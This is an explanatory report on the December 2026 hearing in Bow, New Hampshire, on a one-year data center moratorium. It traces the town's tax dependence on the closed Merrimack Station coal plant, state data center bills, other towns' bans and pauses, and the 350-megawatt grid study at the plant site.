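# The December 2026 hearing in Bow, New Hampshire, on a one-year data center moratorium

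## Bow, its government and its closed coal plant

On 3 December 2026, residents of Bow, New Hampshire, met in the high school auditorium to debate a one-year moratorium on data centers. The draft ordinance would stop the town from approving any "Large, Resource Consuming" development, including data centers, for 12 months. Most of those present opposed a data center, according to WZID's *Public hearing on Data Centers draws supporters from both sides* (2026), but about half a dozen thought the town should consider one for the jobs and tax relief.

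Merrimack Station, a coal plant that paid a large part of Bow's taxes for decades, stopped running in September 2025. When word of a possible data center got out in the late summer of 2026, no developer had applied to build one. The Concord Monitor's *Bow in talks to become site of new data center* calls the plant the most likely site because its owner had asked for a study of connecting a 350-megawatt project to the power grid.

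### Who decides what in Bow

Bow lies just south of Concord, the state capital. Wormald, in *A Bow data center saga promises to be quite the page-turner* (2026), puts its population at about 8,200. The town dates from 1727 and takes its name from a bend, or bow, in the Merrimack River, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The last coal plant in New England is sputtering. What happens next?*

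An elected select board runs the town between its yearly town meetings, with a town manager, David Stack, on the staff. The board has a hand in drawing up the budget. It also has a duty that caused Bow a good deal of trouble: in New Hampshire the selectmen appraise all the property in their town for taxation, utility property included, as Justia's *Appeal of Public Service Company of New Hampshire d/b/a Eversource Energy* (2017) explains. (Bow hires a private firm to do the actual assessing.)

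The planning board reviews plans for new development and drafts changes to the zoning ordinance, the town's law on which uses of land may go where. Only voters can adopt those changes, at town meeting in March, where they also pass or reject the budget and separate questions known as warrant articles. In 2024 they voted on about two dozen articles, on matters such as a drainage culvert, a dump truck and a police cruiser for the dog unit. Voters sometimes reject proposals, as they did in 2012 with a $7.7 million public safety building (Doyle, 2013, *Assessed value of Bow power plant drops nearly $50 million*).

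Kip McDaniel chairs the select board and also represents it on the planning board, according to *Possible hyperscale data center eyed for Bow* (Rains, 2026).

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building full of computer servers that store and process data, including for artificial intelligence. A large center needs a great deal of electricity to run its servers and a way to remove the heat they give off, often with water.

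People in the industry size data centers by their power draw, in megawatts. A megawatt measures how fast a building uses electricity at a given moment, and the amount used over a year also depends on how many hours the building runs. Rains cites IBM's use of "hyperscale" for data centers that draw more than 100 megawatts, and an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that 100 megawatts supplies about 80,000 homes. At that ratio, a 350-megawatt project would use as much power as about 280,000 homes.

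Such conversions are rough. The coal units at Merrimack Station could produce about 438 megawatts, enough for roughly 450,000 homes according to NHPR's *For first time, Bow coal-fired power plant’s bids fail*, but for about 350,000 by the institute's ratio. Either way, the project in the grid study would draw most of what the coal units could generate at full output.

### How the town pays its way

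New Hampshire has no general sales tax and no tax on wages, and its towns rely mainly on property tax. The town estimates what each property is worth, which is its assessed value. The tax rate is the dollars due per $1,000 of that value. In 2026 the Concord Monitor gave Bow's rate as $20. Ronald Jobel, a resident who told the paper he would welcome a data center, pays about $11,000 a year, which at that rate implies an assessed value of around $550,000.

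The rate has one part for the town, one for the county and two for education, according to the New Hampshire Department of Revenue Administration's table of 2025 rates. Schools get the largest share. Early in 2024, Bow's officials expected a town part of $6.57 and a school part of $17.61, according to NH Business Review's *End of Merrimack Station power plant settlement eases Bow’s finances*. The town part was due to fall by 36 cents that year, saving the owner of a $300,000 home $108. The school part was due to rise by $1.01, which would have cost the same owner $303.

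Officials calculate the tax rate by subtracting other income from the spending voters approve, then dividing the remainder by the town's total assessed value. A lower rate therefore need not mean lower taxes. Bow revalued all its property in 2024. Its official total was about $1.31 billion in 2023, and by 2026 McDaniel spoke of $2.5 billion of real estate. When all assessed values nearly double, the rate can fall sharply while tax bills stay the same, so the $20 rate in 2026 does not show that Bow's taxes were lower than a decade earlier, when the rate was near $30.

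One very large property therefore also changes everyone else's tax bill. If a power plant accounts for half of a town's assessed value, it pays half of the taxes the town raises, and homeowners split the other half. If the plant's value then collapses while spending stays the same, the homeowners pay the difference. SAU 51's *2016 property tax rates and commercial industrial property* (2018), a comparison from a New Hampshire school administrative unit, lists hosting a major power plant among the few ways for a town to get a low rate. The others it lists are having miles of valuable waterfront, or being remote, forested and almost empty.

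### The plant as taxpayer

Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), a utility that is now part of Eversource, opened the first unit of Merrimack Station in 1960 and the second in 1968. Trains brought the coal. "Back when it was built, it was the largest taxpayer in town by far," Stack said in WBUR's *New England’s last coal plant has stopped operating, according to its owners*. The revenue let Bow keep its tax rate low, which set off a boom in house building.

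At its height the plant brought in roughly 70% of the town's property tax revenue, the Concord Monitor reported. The paper gives no year, only that PSNH still owned the plant, but the figure must date from the earlier decades. By 2013 all the utility properties in Bow made up about 17% of the tax base, Stack told Doyle. Part of that fall came from the house building, since every new home added to the tax base and so reduced the plant's share.

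The rest came from the electricity market. Gas-fired plants went from generating less than 15% of New England's electricity in 2000 to more than half by 2024, according to Shemkus's *New England’s final coal plant shuts down years ahead of schedule*. Gas was cheaper. Solar panels then met much of the daytime demand, leaving short evening peaks that a coal plant heats up too slowly to serve well. Merrimack Station had run at 70 to 80% of its capacity in the early 2000s. Inside Climate News' *New England Says Goodbye to Coal as Merrimack Station Powers Down* reports that the plant never got above 8% in its last six years.

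Taxpayers felt this abruptly in 2013. George Sansoucy, the town's appraiser, based his value for the plant on forecasts of fuel prices and the power it could sell. Coal had become more expensive in 2012 while gas and electricity had not, and the plant had run at least 35 to 40% less than forecast. He cut its value from $143.5 million to $93.5 million. Residential values stayed level, and Stack expected the tax rate to rise from $29.07 to $30.28, about a dollar more than the town had planned. That extra dollar adds $300 a year to the tax on a $300,000 home. Stack also proposed leaving several vacant jobs unfilled, including a police officer's.

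### The lawsuit and the refunds

PSNH thought even the lower figures were too high. It had sued in September 2013 over the plant's 2012 value, and the case grew to include the 2013 value, two small emergency turbines on the site, and the company's power lines and substations in town. Bow had valued all this property at $159 million. In October 2016, Judge Richard McNamara of the Superior Court valued it at about $66.6 million for 2012 and $67.4 million for 2013, according to Caitlin Andrews (2017), in *Merrimack Station valuation case to go before Supreme Court*.

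The two appraisals of Merrimack Station differed by more than half, largely because of a disagreement over whether to value it as a regulated plant or a merchant plant. A regulated utility can recover the costs of its power plants from its customers, so its plants have a fairly safe income even when they seldom run. A merchant plant earns only what the market pays. Bow wanted the court to value Merrimack Station as a regulated plant, which it was at the time. PSNH's expert valued it as a merchant plant that, by his figures, lost money.

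In its other main argument, Bow asked why PSNH had spent $422 million on a scrubber, a device that removes mercury from coal smoke, if the plant was worth little. The company's lawyer answered that it had to install the scrubber or close the plant, and that fracking had since made gas cheap and changed the market. The scrubber didn't add to Bow's tax base, because it counted as a tax-exempt treatment facility and both sides agreed to subtract its value from the plant's.

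Bow lost again on appeal. In *Public Service Company of New Hampshire v. Town of Bow* (2018), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that fair market value is a question of fact, that no single appraisal method binds a court, and that a trial judge may believe whichever expert he finds more credible. It did not rule that PSNH's method was the right one. The justices repeated an earlier remark that the search for such a value resembles "a snipe hunt carried on at midnight on a moonless landscape." In October 2017, Eversource, which had to sell its power plants, announced a price of $75 million for Merrimack Station. That price was much closer to the judge's figure than to the town's, though the comparison is inexact because the sale included the scrubber and excluded the transmission lines.

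Bow's refunds came in two parts. In 2018, the year of the ruling, the town paid back $5.5 million for 2012 and 2013. It then agreed to pay another $10 million for 2014 to 2018, the Concord Monitor reported in 2019, because it expected to lose a second case before the same judge and to spend well over $250,000 on lawyers. Of the $10 million, $4.25 million was due in the first year, most of it from money the town had set aside. The rest took the form of tax reductions of about $1.5 million a year on the property that Eversource still owned in Bow. Together the two refunds exceeded the $13.9 million that the town levied in property taxes in 2018.

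In a statement quoted in NHPR's *Bow Will Repay $10M In Settlement With Eversource*, officials warned of "years of austerity" as Bow moved away from relying on one taxpayer. The last settlement payment was in 2024, and the town's operating budget dropped from $12 million to $11.4 million. Some residents remember the episode when they hear about a new large taxpayer. Muriel Orcutt told the Concord Monitor in 2026 that the history of "that old coal place" was not very good, and that she wanted more information before taking a side on a data center.

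### The last years of coal

The buyer was Granite Shore Power, a company that investors had set up to acquire Eversource's plants. It kept Merrimack Station going largely on capacity payments. ISO New England, which runs the region's grid, held a yearly auction in which power plants promised to be available three years later, and it paid the winners whether or not they had to run. In 2023 the coal units failed to win for the first time. The price was about $2.60 a month for each kilowatt of capacity, so the 438 megawatts that lost would have earned about $1.1 million a month.

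The plant also exceeded an emissions limit by about 70% in a February 2023 test, then cancelled four attempts to repeat the test, according to WBUR's *New England’s last coal plants will close by 2028* (2024). In March 2024 Granite Shore Power agreed to stop burning coal there by 2028. WBUR describes the agreement as part of a settlement with two environmental groups that had sued, the Conservation Law Foundation and the Sierra Club. The company called its decision voluntary.

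The plant closed for financial reasons well before the deadline. The Concord Monitor reported in October 2025 that the coal units had stopped being eligible for capacity payments that year and could not cover their costs by selling electricity day to day. Commercial operation ended on 12 September 2025. The company made no public announcement at the time, according to the Sierra Club's *Last New England Coal Plant Closes Three Years Ahead of Retirement Date* (2025). Stack had known the plant would close, but he told WBUR, "I thought they had a little more time."

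Bow lost less tax when the plant closed than most accounts suggest. The Concord Monitor wrote that the town depended on the station for "a hefty chunk" of its property tax, and The Christian Science Monitor had earlier put the share at about 8% of the tax base. Bow's returns to the state indicate a much smaller share. The Town of Bow's *MS1 Summary of Inventory Property Valuation 2019* (2019) lists the utility property of GSP Merrimack LLC, the Granite Shore company that held the plant, at $23.9 million. The Town of Bow's *2023 Summary Inventory of Valuation MS 1* (2023) lists it at $8.9 million, under 1% of the town's total. The 8% figure probably came from the share for all of Bow's utilities, including power lines and gas pipes, which it matches.

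At the town and school rates expected for 2024, $8.9 million of property would bring in a little over $200,000 a year, compared with the more than $5 million PSNH paid in 2012. Unless the town taxed much of the site under another category, nearly all of the loss came before the plant shut, and residents had already absorbed it in their own tax bills. New businesses made up for some of it. Over about 15 years, officials changed zoning rules to attract developers, and firms such as DHL opened distribution centers. Taxes from new commercial development overtook the plant's a few years before it closed. But Stack did not expect many more such opportunities, which helps explain why some officials took an interest when a data center came up.

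### The site and the solar plan

Granite Shore Power owns 343 acres at the plant, according to the Concord Monitor, though Rains gives about 400 and the company has said nearly 400. The land is largely open and lies along the Merrimack River, which could supply cooling water. A rail line runs to the site. It also has a 115-kilovolt connection to the grid, and new connections of this kind are slow and expensive to build. Two small kerosene-fired turbines still run there when demand peaks.

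Those features first attracted a different plan. *NH residents voice mixed feelings on one-year data center moratorium in Bow* (Wisniewski, 2026) reports that Heather Johnston stood outside the hearing on 3 December with a sign on which she asked what had happened to the "renewable energy park," a phrase Granite Shore Power itself had used. In *Last Coal Plants in New England to Voluntarily Close* (2024), the company promised to turn the property into a clean energy center "for generations to come." WBUR reported that the plan included about 100 megawatts of solar panels, with batteries, which was large for a state that had about 260 megawatts of solar in total in 2023. Shemkus describes the project as 120 megawatts of solar and storage combined, and two state senators who praised it in 2024 also expected hydrogen and biodiesel.

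The company's language became vaguer after the plant closed. In October 2025 its president, Jim Andrews, still said, "We are moving forward with the commitments we made in March 2024," according to a report in the Valley News. The Concord Monitor's version of the same report describes the company as only hoping to go forward, and adds a statement that it continued "to consider all opportunities for redevelopment." Shemkus asked for more detail that month and got none. Stack said the company had never sat down with the town to discuss the site's future. The filing for the grid study came in April 2026, and no solar farm had been built by then.

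David Brooks, who writes about science and energy for the Concord Monitor, argues that finances and regulations now favor a data center over solar panels on this land. He blames what he calls the Trump administration's "deliberate destruction of anything competing with fossil fuels." Inside Climate News wrote in 2025 that the administration's moves against renewable energy incentives left such projects uncertain.

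The company's earlier statements lend this some support. In a 2024 article, Granite Shore Power called the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 federal law that subsidized clean energy, "key to spurring transition projects like these," and a plan that relied on those subsidies would suffer when they shrank. But that is an inference. Granite Shore Power did not respond when Rains asked for comment on the grid study, and the reasons on record for the missing solar farm come from journalists. The owner might have chosen a large customer for the site over solar even with the subsidies intact. A data center would not necessarily rule out solar, though, since Brooks himself guesses that the 343 acres could hold both a data center and many solar panels.

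## How other New Hampshire towns and the legislature handled data centers in 2026

New Hampshire had no large data centers when Bow considered a moratorium. In March 2026, the tracking site Data Center Map listed ten data centers in the state, the third fewest in the country. Five were in Manchester, with one each in Keene, Lebanon, Littleton, Laconia and Portsmouth, according to NHPR's *Canterbury voters to consider banning data centers from coming to town* (2026). None was in Merrimack County, where Bow is. In his state politics column *Distant Dome*, Rayno (2026) counts more than a dozen, lists Bedford as another location, and describes them all as small or medium-sized.

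The state had no law defining or regulating data centers either. Legislators proposed several bills in 2026, some to keep data centers out and some to let them in, but nearly all failed, so towns that wanted rules had to write their own.

### House Bill 1265, a one-year pause for the whole state

House Bill 1265, whose main sponsor was Peter Schmidt, a Democrat from Dover, would have banned starting construction of new data centers anywhere in New Hampshire for one year after it took effect. Meanwhile, three representatives and a senator would have studied their environmental impact.

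HB1265 was loosely drafted. Its text, in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1265 (2026) Detail* (2026), defines a data center as a facility with "a large group of networked computer servers" and sets no minimum size or power draw. It also gives the study committee a first deadline of November 2025, two months before the session in which legislators would consider the bill.

At the hearing on 11 February, Schmidt called data centers "water hogs" and "electricity hogs" and said the state should study data centers before allowing them (Rayno, 2026, *Lawmakers Want to Ban Data Center Construction for a Year*). The NH Rivers Management Advisory Committee (2026) wrote in support of his bill. Carry Spier, a Democrat from Nashua, pointed out that the state's existing small data centers caused none of the problems Schmidt described, and asked whether the bill exempted such centers. Schmidt answered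 that it dealt with large ones and that construction cost might be used to distinguish the two, but the bill's text made no such distinction.

The state's Business and Industry Association also complained about vague definitions. Its representative, DJ Burke, added that few large data centers were coming to New Hampshire, and that a pause would send the wrong message to other companies thinking of moving there. Koutroubas (2026), writing for the Associated General Contractors of New Hampshire, which has its office in Bow, called the moratorium "the most extreme policy option available."

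A week later the House commerce committee voted 15-0 against the bill. The full House rejected it by voice vote on 11 March, as New Hampshire General Court's *prohibiting the construction of data centers in the state* (2026) shows. The bill was on the consent calendar, a list of bills that the House votes on together without debate.

In February the House had also refused to encourage data centers with tax incentives when it killed House Bill 1739, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1739 (2026)* (2026). The day after HB 1265 died, the House rejected House Bill 1722 in a fairly close vote, 185-156. That bill was meant to protect other customers' electricity bills by having the state's utility regulator create a separate rate class for very large users of power. Before the vote, the Republican Michael Vose called it "a data center killer bill in disguise," as Business NH Magazine's *'Right to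 compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop* reported. The House did pass a bill that week declaring a "right to compute," meaning a right to use computational tools for any purpose unless the government can show that a use is dangerous. Its sponsor, the New Boston Republican Keith Ammon, then turned to the session's other main data center bill.

### Senate Bill 439, which reversed direction

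Senate Bill 439 began as an attempt by Senator Debra Altschiller, a Democrat from Stratham, to limit data centers to commercial and industrial districts and set statewide minimum standards that towns could add to. The original version, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (2025), required a developer to provide written confirmation from the electric utility that enough power would be available within two years of construction. Within 300 feet of a residential district, a data center's noise could not exceed the background level by more than 5%. Generators and transformers had to be at least 150 feet from homes and public roads, and a 30-foot belt of trees had to surround the site.

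The Senate removed nearly all of this and passed the rest 16-8 on 29 January. Under Altschiller's version, a town "may permit" data centers in commercial and industrial districts. The Senate changed this to say that they "are allowed" there, subject to local land use regulations, which turned an option for towns into something close to an obligation. The New Hampshire Planners Association (2026), which represents almost 200 professional planners, objected in April that the bill forced towns to allow data centers in those districts. Altschiller called what was left of her bill "a shell" and asked a House committee to restore the original.

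The committee went further in the other direction. Ammon and the committee's chair, Brookline Republican Diane Pauer, wrote New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2026-1807h to SB439 (2026)* (2026), which had two main provisions. It would make data centers a permitted use "by right" in commercial and industrial districts, so a developer who met the ordinary rules would need no special permission. It would also bar towns from restricting data centers more than other permitted uses in the same district, except through ordinances "of general applicability," meaning rules that apply to every kind of development.

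Pauer argued that a data center is a business and "shouldn't be treated any differently than any other type of enterprise." Her opponents replied that few other businesses need so much power and water or make such constant noise. Eleana Colby, a Democrat who represents Bow, called the amendment "negligent and irresponsible" and warned that, combined with other zoning exemptions, it could put data centers near housing. Jim Maggiore of North Hampton, another critic, thought data centers were inevitable and valuable but wanted more research before the state wrote rules for them. NHPR's *Bill would forbid NH towns from enacting regulations specific to data centers* (2026) reported that the committee approved the amended bill 11-9 on party lines on 5 May.

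If the bill had become law, a town would have found it very hard to defend a moratorium in its industrial districts that covered only data centers. Bow's draft might have been easier to defend because it covers any development that uses large amounts of power or water, so the town could have argued that it was generally applicable. But the draft names data centers, and a developer would surely have pointed that out.

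On 14 May the House voted 304-11 to table the bill, setting it aside without deciding on its contents, which left the question unsettled. Rains (2026) reports in *House sets 'by right' data center zoning bill aside in decisive vote* that Ammon, who had co-written the amendment, made the motion and that it passed without further discussion. It was the last day for the House to act on Senate bills, and reviving this one later would have taken a two-thirds majority. Rayno wonders whether the bill "died without a fight" because Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, had spoken against large data centers on television that week.

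The House never voted on the amendment itself, so the 304-11 vote does not show overwhelming support for local control. The 304 included Democrats who strongly opposed the amendment and at least one Republican who had written it. SB 439 died when the session ended on 19 August, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *SB439 (2026) Detail* (2026). Towns kept their existing zoning powers but got no state standards to rely on. "And it's not a whole lot," Altschiller said of the rules towns had in place, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham residents say they don't want a data center in town* (2026).

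### Canterbury bans data centers before anyone proposes one

Canterbury, a town of just over 2,000 people north of Concord, acted first. On 10 March, the day before the House killed HB 1265, its voters adopted a zoning amendment banning data centers. No developer had shown interest in the town, which has little commercial or industrial land.

The planning board acted anyway, partly for legal reasons. Its chair, Brendan O'Donnell, said Canterbury allows any kind of project that its ordinance does not explicitly forbid. Adopting a ban in advance might therefore spare the town an expensive lawsuit if a developer proposed a data center and residents opposed it. The board also cited damage to water supplies and other environmental harm.

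Rich Marcou, the vice-chair, and Clifton Mathieu, an alternate member, voted against sending the question to the voters. Marcou said, "I just don't think that they're coming here," and both men objected that the wording lumped AI data centers together with traditional ones. The wording does cover both. The board said it was aiming at large commercial facilities, but the definition in the Town of Canterbury's *2026 Warrant Article 4* (2026) covers any building used mainly to store, process or transmit data for commercial purposes or for third parties, with no minimum size. It exempts home equipment and the servers that a business runs on site for its own use. All other data centers are "Not Allowed in all zones."

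### Nottingham and the warehouse on Route 4

Nottingham, a town of about 5,200 people, did have a developer. Thomas Moulton, a businessman from the Seacoast region, wanted to turn a vacant 200,000-square-foot warehouse on Route 4 into a data center.

Moulton was due to meet the planning board on 27 May for a preliminary talk before any formal application. By that afternoon, a petition against the project had more than 25,000 signatures, nearly five times the town's population, so most signers must have lived elsewhere. The petition cited noise, energy costs, water use and 30 to 40 acres of wetlands on the site, and said the site was in the watershed of the federally protected Lamprey River. Moulton withdrew a few hours before the meeting. His lawyer's letter said he would do more research and might bring the project back, according to NHPR's *Nottingham data center proposal withdrawn after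 backlash* (2026).

Residents still filled the school gym that evening. A week later the planning board's chair, Drew Stevens, had a draft 12-month moratorium ready. It still needed a legal review, a planning board vote, a public hearing and a select board decision to call a special town meeting. The planning board backed it unanimously that summer. NHPR's *Nottingham's 12-month moratorium on data center construction heads to a town vote* (2026) adds that Moulton was by then reportedly considering a return.

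In September, Nottingham voters approved a data center moratorium by 1,335 to 143, or about 90%. Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* reports that Denise and Jim Metcalf said at the polls that they vote for opposite parties. "We agree on the data center thing," Denise said. News of the grid study in Bow had come out the week before the vote.

Nottingham's ordinance describes the year as time to study the effects of data centers on land use, infrastructure and town finances. But Stevens, the official who drafted the moratorium, said in June that the pause would give the board time to change the zoning to prohibit data centers. A subcommittee began work on permanent rules for voters to consider at town meeting in the spring. Supporters of a pause in Bow who say they only want time to learn have to address Nottingham's example, because a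 developer considering Bow will know of it too.

### Rochester tries to hide the welcome mat

Rochester is a city, so its council can change the zoning without a town meeting. Nobody had applied to build a data center there, but the mayor, Chuck Grassie, became alarmed when someone at a social gathering mentioned 180 acres of available industrial land and asked whether he would be interested in a data center. He replied "Not a chance in hell," by his own account in NH Business Review's *Rochester looks to block data centers with zoning law*.

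Grassie first wanted a moratorium, but he understood that state law would limit it to a year. He also believed that the law did not let the city ban data centers outright. The city manager suggested that Rochester instead prohibit them in every district except the Recycling Industrial zone and require a conditional use permit there. The planning board grants these permits only to projects that meet conditions set out in the ordinance. Grassie said the city had dealt with adult entertainment in the same way.

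The plan depends heavily on one landowner. Waste Management, which runs the Turnkey Landfill, owns seven of the zone's 12 properties. Grassie was confident after an informal talk that the company did not want a data center. But its seven properties cover more than 975 acres, almost three times what Granite Shore Power owns in Bow, and the landfill is scheduled to close in 2034. If the company changed its mind, the ordinance would have reserved a large district for data centers.

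The planning board endorsed the ordinance on 17 August, somewhat reluctantly, since its chair wanted to learn more about data centers first. At the council's hearing the next evening, residents spoke against data centers for almost two hours. The City of Rochester (2026) wrote that the council would make its final decision at a later meeting, and NHPR's *Rochester residents voice opposition to data centers* (2026) gave the date of the planned vote as 1 September. WZID's *Rochester enacts new ordinance on data centers* reported that the ordinance took effect at the 18 August meeting, which looks like a mistake.

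If Grassie is right about the law, the ban Canterbury adopted five months earlier is open to challenge, and so is the permanent ban Stevens wants for Nottingham. But Canterbury has no developer, so nobody there has an obvious reason to sue.

### Lowell, Holyoke and Maine

Lowell, Massachusetts, down the Merrimack River from Bow, has had a data center since 2015. The Markley Group runs it in a former pasta factory surrounded by houses. Jake Fortes, who lives next door, told WBUR that the cooling system reverberates through his walls and that diesel fumes from the backup generators keep him from enjoying his yard (*Opposition to data centers grows in Mass. cities and towns*).

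On 10 March 2026 the city council of Lowell, Massachusetts, voted 10-0, with one abstention, for a one-year moratorium on new or expanded data centers. Employees of the data center operator Markley and union construction workers had urged the councilors not to threaten their jobs. According to the local newsletter *Lowell Politics* (2026), the council voted for the pause anyway because it would expire after a year and stopped only Markley's expansion, so the existing jobs seemed safe. Bow has no such jobs to protect, which makes a pause easier to vote for. It also has no residents who can describe living beside a data center.

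Holyoke, in western Massachusetts, voted 9-4 in June to ban new data centers permanently, exempting the one computing center already operating there. The city turned away a developer who had planned a 20-megawatt project in an empty mill, powered by the city's hydroelectricity. According to NEPM's *Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium* (2026), Benjamin Marshall, of the company behind the project, said people had been afraid of "giant hyperscale campuses elsewhere" and that he never got enough of a chance to explain how his project differed. A developer in Bow could not make that argument for a 350-megawatt project.

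Maine came closest to a statewide pause. Its legislature passed a bill, LD 307, to stop data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 while a new council studied their effects, according to TechInsights' *The Maine Event* (2026). The threshold clearly excluded small server rooms, which avoided the problem Schmidt's bill had in New Hampshire. But Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected to the lack of an exemption for a $550 million data center planned in Jay, a former mill town that she said "needs those jobs," and not to a moratorium itself. Mills instead signed a law that excluded data centers from a state business tax incentive program, and said she would set up a study council by executive order.

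Jay resembles Bow more closely than any of the New Hampshire towns do, because it too lost an industrial plant and might see a data center as the replacement. But Jay had an actual project with a stated price, so its officials had a specific proposal to defend. Elsewhere in Maine, the veto did little to slow the opposition. In November, voters in eight more towns approved bans by wide margins, including a permanent one in North Berwick, according to *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* (O'Connor, 2026).

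## The grid study and the reaction in Bow, April to September 2026

Bow had no project as definite as the one in Jay. In April 2026, a "viability assessment agreement" between Granite Shore Power and Eversource appeared in the records of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the agency that regulates interstate transmission of electricity. Under the agreement, Eversource would study the effects of connecting a 350-megawatt project to its system.

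### What the filing covers and leaves out

The Concord Monitor, quoting the filing, reported on 1 September that the study would look for "possible adverse impacts" of the connection and identify "the supporting infrastructure needed to mitigate such possible impacts." A very large new customer can overload nearby lines and transformers, or lower the voltage for other customers in the area. Fixing this might require a bigger transformer, a new substation or another line, and the cost can decide whether a project goes ahead.

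The coal plant's old connection carried up to about 438 megawatts out of Bow. A data center would draw power in from generators elsewhere, perhaps over lines that never had to carry so much in that direction, so the old connection doesn't establish whether the grid could supply one.

The filing doesn't specify the type of project or its exact location, so someone who read only the filing could not have known that it had to do with a data center. Rains adds that it contains nothing about how the facility would get its power. That is a large gap, because a project that bought all its electricity from the grid would affect Bow and the region differently from one that ran its own generators on site.

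The study is not evidence that Eversource wants a data center in Bow. Eversource spokesman William Hinkle told the Concord Monitor that the law requires the company to respond to all developers' proposals and to provide information or conduct studies. He said it has "no role in determining whether potential projects are allowed to interconnect" if the developer will pay the associated costs and gets the necessary local, state and federal approvals. He told Rains that Eversource was "concerned" about what large new users might do to the grid.

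The study also does not show that anyone will build a data center. Hinkle said Eversource had received several requests of this kind in New Hampshire and that Granite Shore Power's was the largest. Rains describes the study as preliminary and exploratory. If the project goes ahead, it will need more grid and power studies, and then permits at each level of government.

### How the news came out

On 31 August, about four months after the filing, Donald Kreis drew attention to Bow in a post on X. Kreis is New Hampshire's consumer advocate, a state official who represents residential utility customers. He wrote that at a meeting with his staff and the state Department of Energy, an Eversource representative had "let slip that they've been talking with a developer" who was considering a data center of "up to 200 MW" in Bow.

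On Tuesday a town official, whom the Concord Monitor did not name, confirmed "high-level discussions" with a company about bringing a data center to town. Davis (2026) reported in *Politicians Pile On Calls for Moratorium as Data Centers Talks In Bow* that by Wednesday state lawmakers and local officials were calling for a moratorium.

Kreis's figure of 200 megawatts differs from the filing's 350, and neither Eversource nor Granite Shore Power has publicly explained why, so any explanation is a guess. Granite Shore Power might have asked about the most the site could take while one interested developer wanted less. The developer may also have changed its plans between April and August, or the two figures may belong to different projects.

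The 350 figure comes from a formal document that doesn't mention a data center, while the 200 figure comes from Kreis's account of a remark about a data center at a meeting. Either figure would make the project a hyperscale data center, so the discrepancy matters less for the town's decision on a moratorium than it would for an application.

### Two views on the select board

Kip McDaniel, the select board's chair, would neither confirm nor deny that a company was interested, but he was willing to discuss the idea in general. He told the Concord Monitor that Bow had spent 15 years trying to attract business to the parts of town zoned for it, and that in a town with $2.5 billion of real estate, a data center would be "an absolute game changer for our town's tax base." He told Rains that data centers "can be valued very highly," which can be a great help where towns rely on property tax.

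McDaniel promised a "very robust planning process" with opportunities for public comment. He said the town should study the idea of a data center thoroughly and decide it "on the merits," but he didn't say the town should accept one. As a member of the planning board, he would take part in that process.

Eleana Colby, a member of Bow's select board, had fought the "by right" zoning amendment in the legislature that spring. She too said residents would have a voice if a developer applied, but she argued that state law gave towns no clear framework for writing data center ordinances. In a statement to the Concord Monitor, she called for a statewide pause until towns had protections and "the tools they need."

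Colby's complaint about state law was fair, since Senate Bill 439 had died without setting statewide standards. But towns still had their ordinary zoning powers, which Canterbury had already used.

Both officials wanted careful study, so their positions are closer than they sound. McDaniel expected the planning board to do it when it had an application to review, while Colby wanted the rules first. The order matters because a board has to review an application under the existing ordinance, and Bow had no ordinance written with data centers in mind.

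### The governor and the plans for 2027

Governor Kelly Ayotte supported a moratorium before the news from Bow. In August she told the Portsmouth Rotary Club that putting a data center in the state made no sense "at all," the Concord Monitor reported, citing the Portsmouth Herald. She was running for re-election, and voters in several communities were considering local pauses.

On Tuesday, 1 September, Ayotte told Rains, "I will always advocate for our towns to decide what's best for them," but said there were too many unknowns and she favored a moratorium "for the time being." The next day she went further, saying she was against "putting any data center in the state of New Hampshire." According to WSHU's *Ayotte opposes potential Bow data center, plans to propose statewide moratorium*, she had not spoken to anyone in Bow and would oppose the project even if the town wanted it.

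Ayotte's main reason was that a data center would raise energy prices. She said the head of ISO New England had confirmed this to her and agreed that such development was "not sustainable" for New England. In a milder public statement that week, ISO New England spokeswoman Mary Cate Colapietro told Rains that New England had seen less data center development than other regions, that this could change, and that "the region needs to be prepared in the event development accelerates." Her statement does not support a ban, though it also does not contradict Ayotte's account of a private conversation.

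She planned to put the moratorium in the policy part of her next budget and wanted it to last "a period of years," long enough to study energy, water and noise. It could not take effect before July 2027. WSHU noted that an executive order could impose a ban sooner, but she described using the budget.

Democrats in the State House announced their own plans on the same Wednesday. One bill would pause new data center projects for 24 months, twice as long as the statewide pause the House had rejected in March. The Concord Monitor reported that the other would make any data center using at least 30 megawatts pay for the infrastructure and resources it consumes, so that the utility's other customers would not have to. Both figures for Bow are far above that threshold. The second bill has much the same purpose as House Bill 1722, which the House also rejected in March.

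A statewide pause had better prospects in September than in the spring, because the Republican governor and the Democratic lawmakers now both wanted one, and a longer one than the House had rejected. However, they had not agreed on a common text, and still faced the harder task of defining which buildings it would cover.

None of these proposals could help Bow in 2026. The Democrats had written their two bills for the 2027 session, which had not opened when Bow held its hearing on 3 December. Ayotte's proposal depended on a budget that was at least seven months away. Until the state acted, only the town could stop a developer from applying under the existing rules.

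### What residents said in early September

In the first days after the news, the Concord Monitor found residents divided. Ronald Jobel, who had watched the plant's vapor rise for years from his home on Golden View Drive, called a data center "an excellent use of a property." He hoped it would hold taxes steady for "a couple or five years." He also expected cleaner air than in the coal years, "because we know these guys are not going to use coal." He is very probably right about coal, but the filing leaves open whether the project would have another kind of generator.

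Lyn Lull lives about a mile from the plant and had hoped for a clean energy hub there. She pictured a data center as a huge concrete building that would drain the grid, threaten wildlife and pollute the Merrimack River. She also distrusted the kind of company that would own it, saying such companies invest a little to get a foothold and stop caring about the town "once they're locked in there" and nobody can force them out. A good environmental review would not resolve this distrust, because it concerns how an owner behaves after the town approves the project and has little left to bargain with.

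Van Mosher wanted more information and criticized neighbors for deciding against a data center without doing any research. He trusted the town to turn down a bad project. "But if there's an opportunity to lower our taxes," he said, Bow should take a close look.

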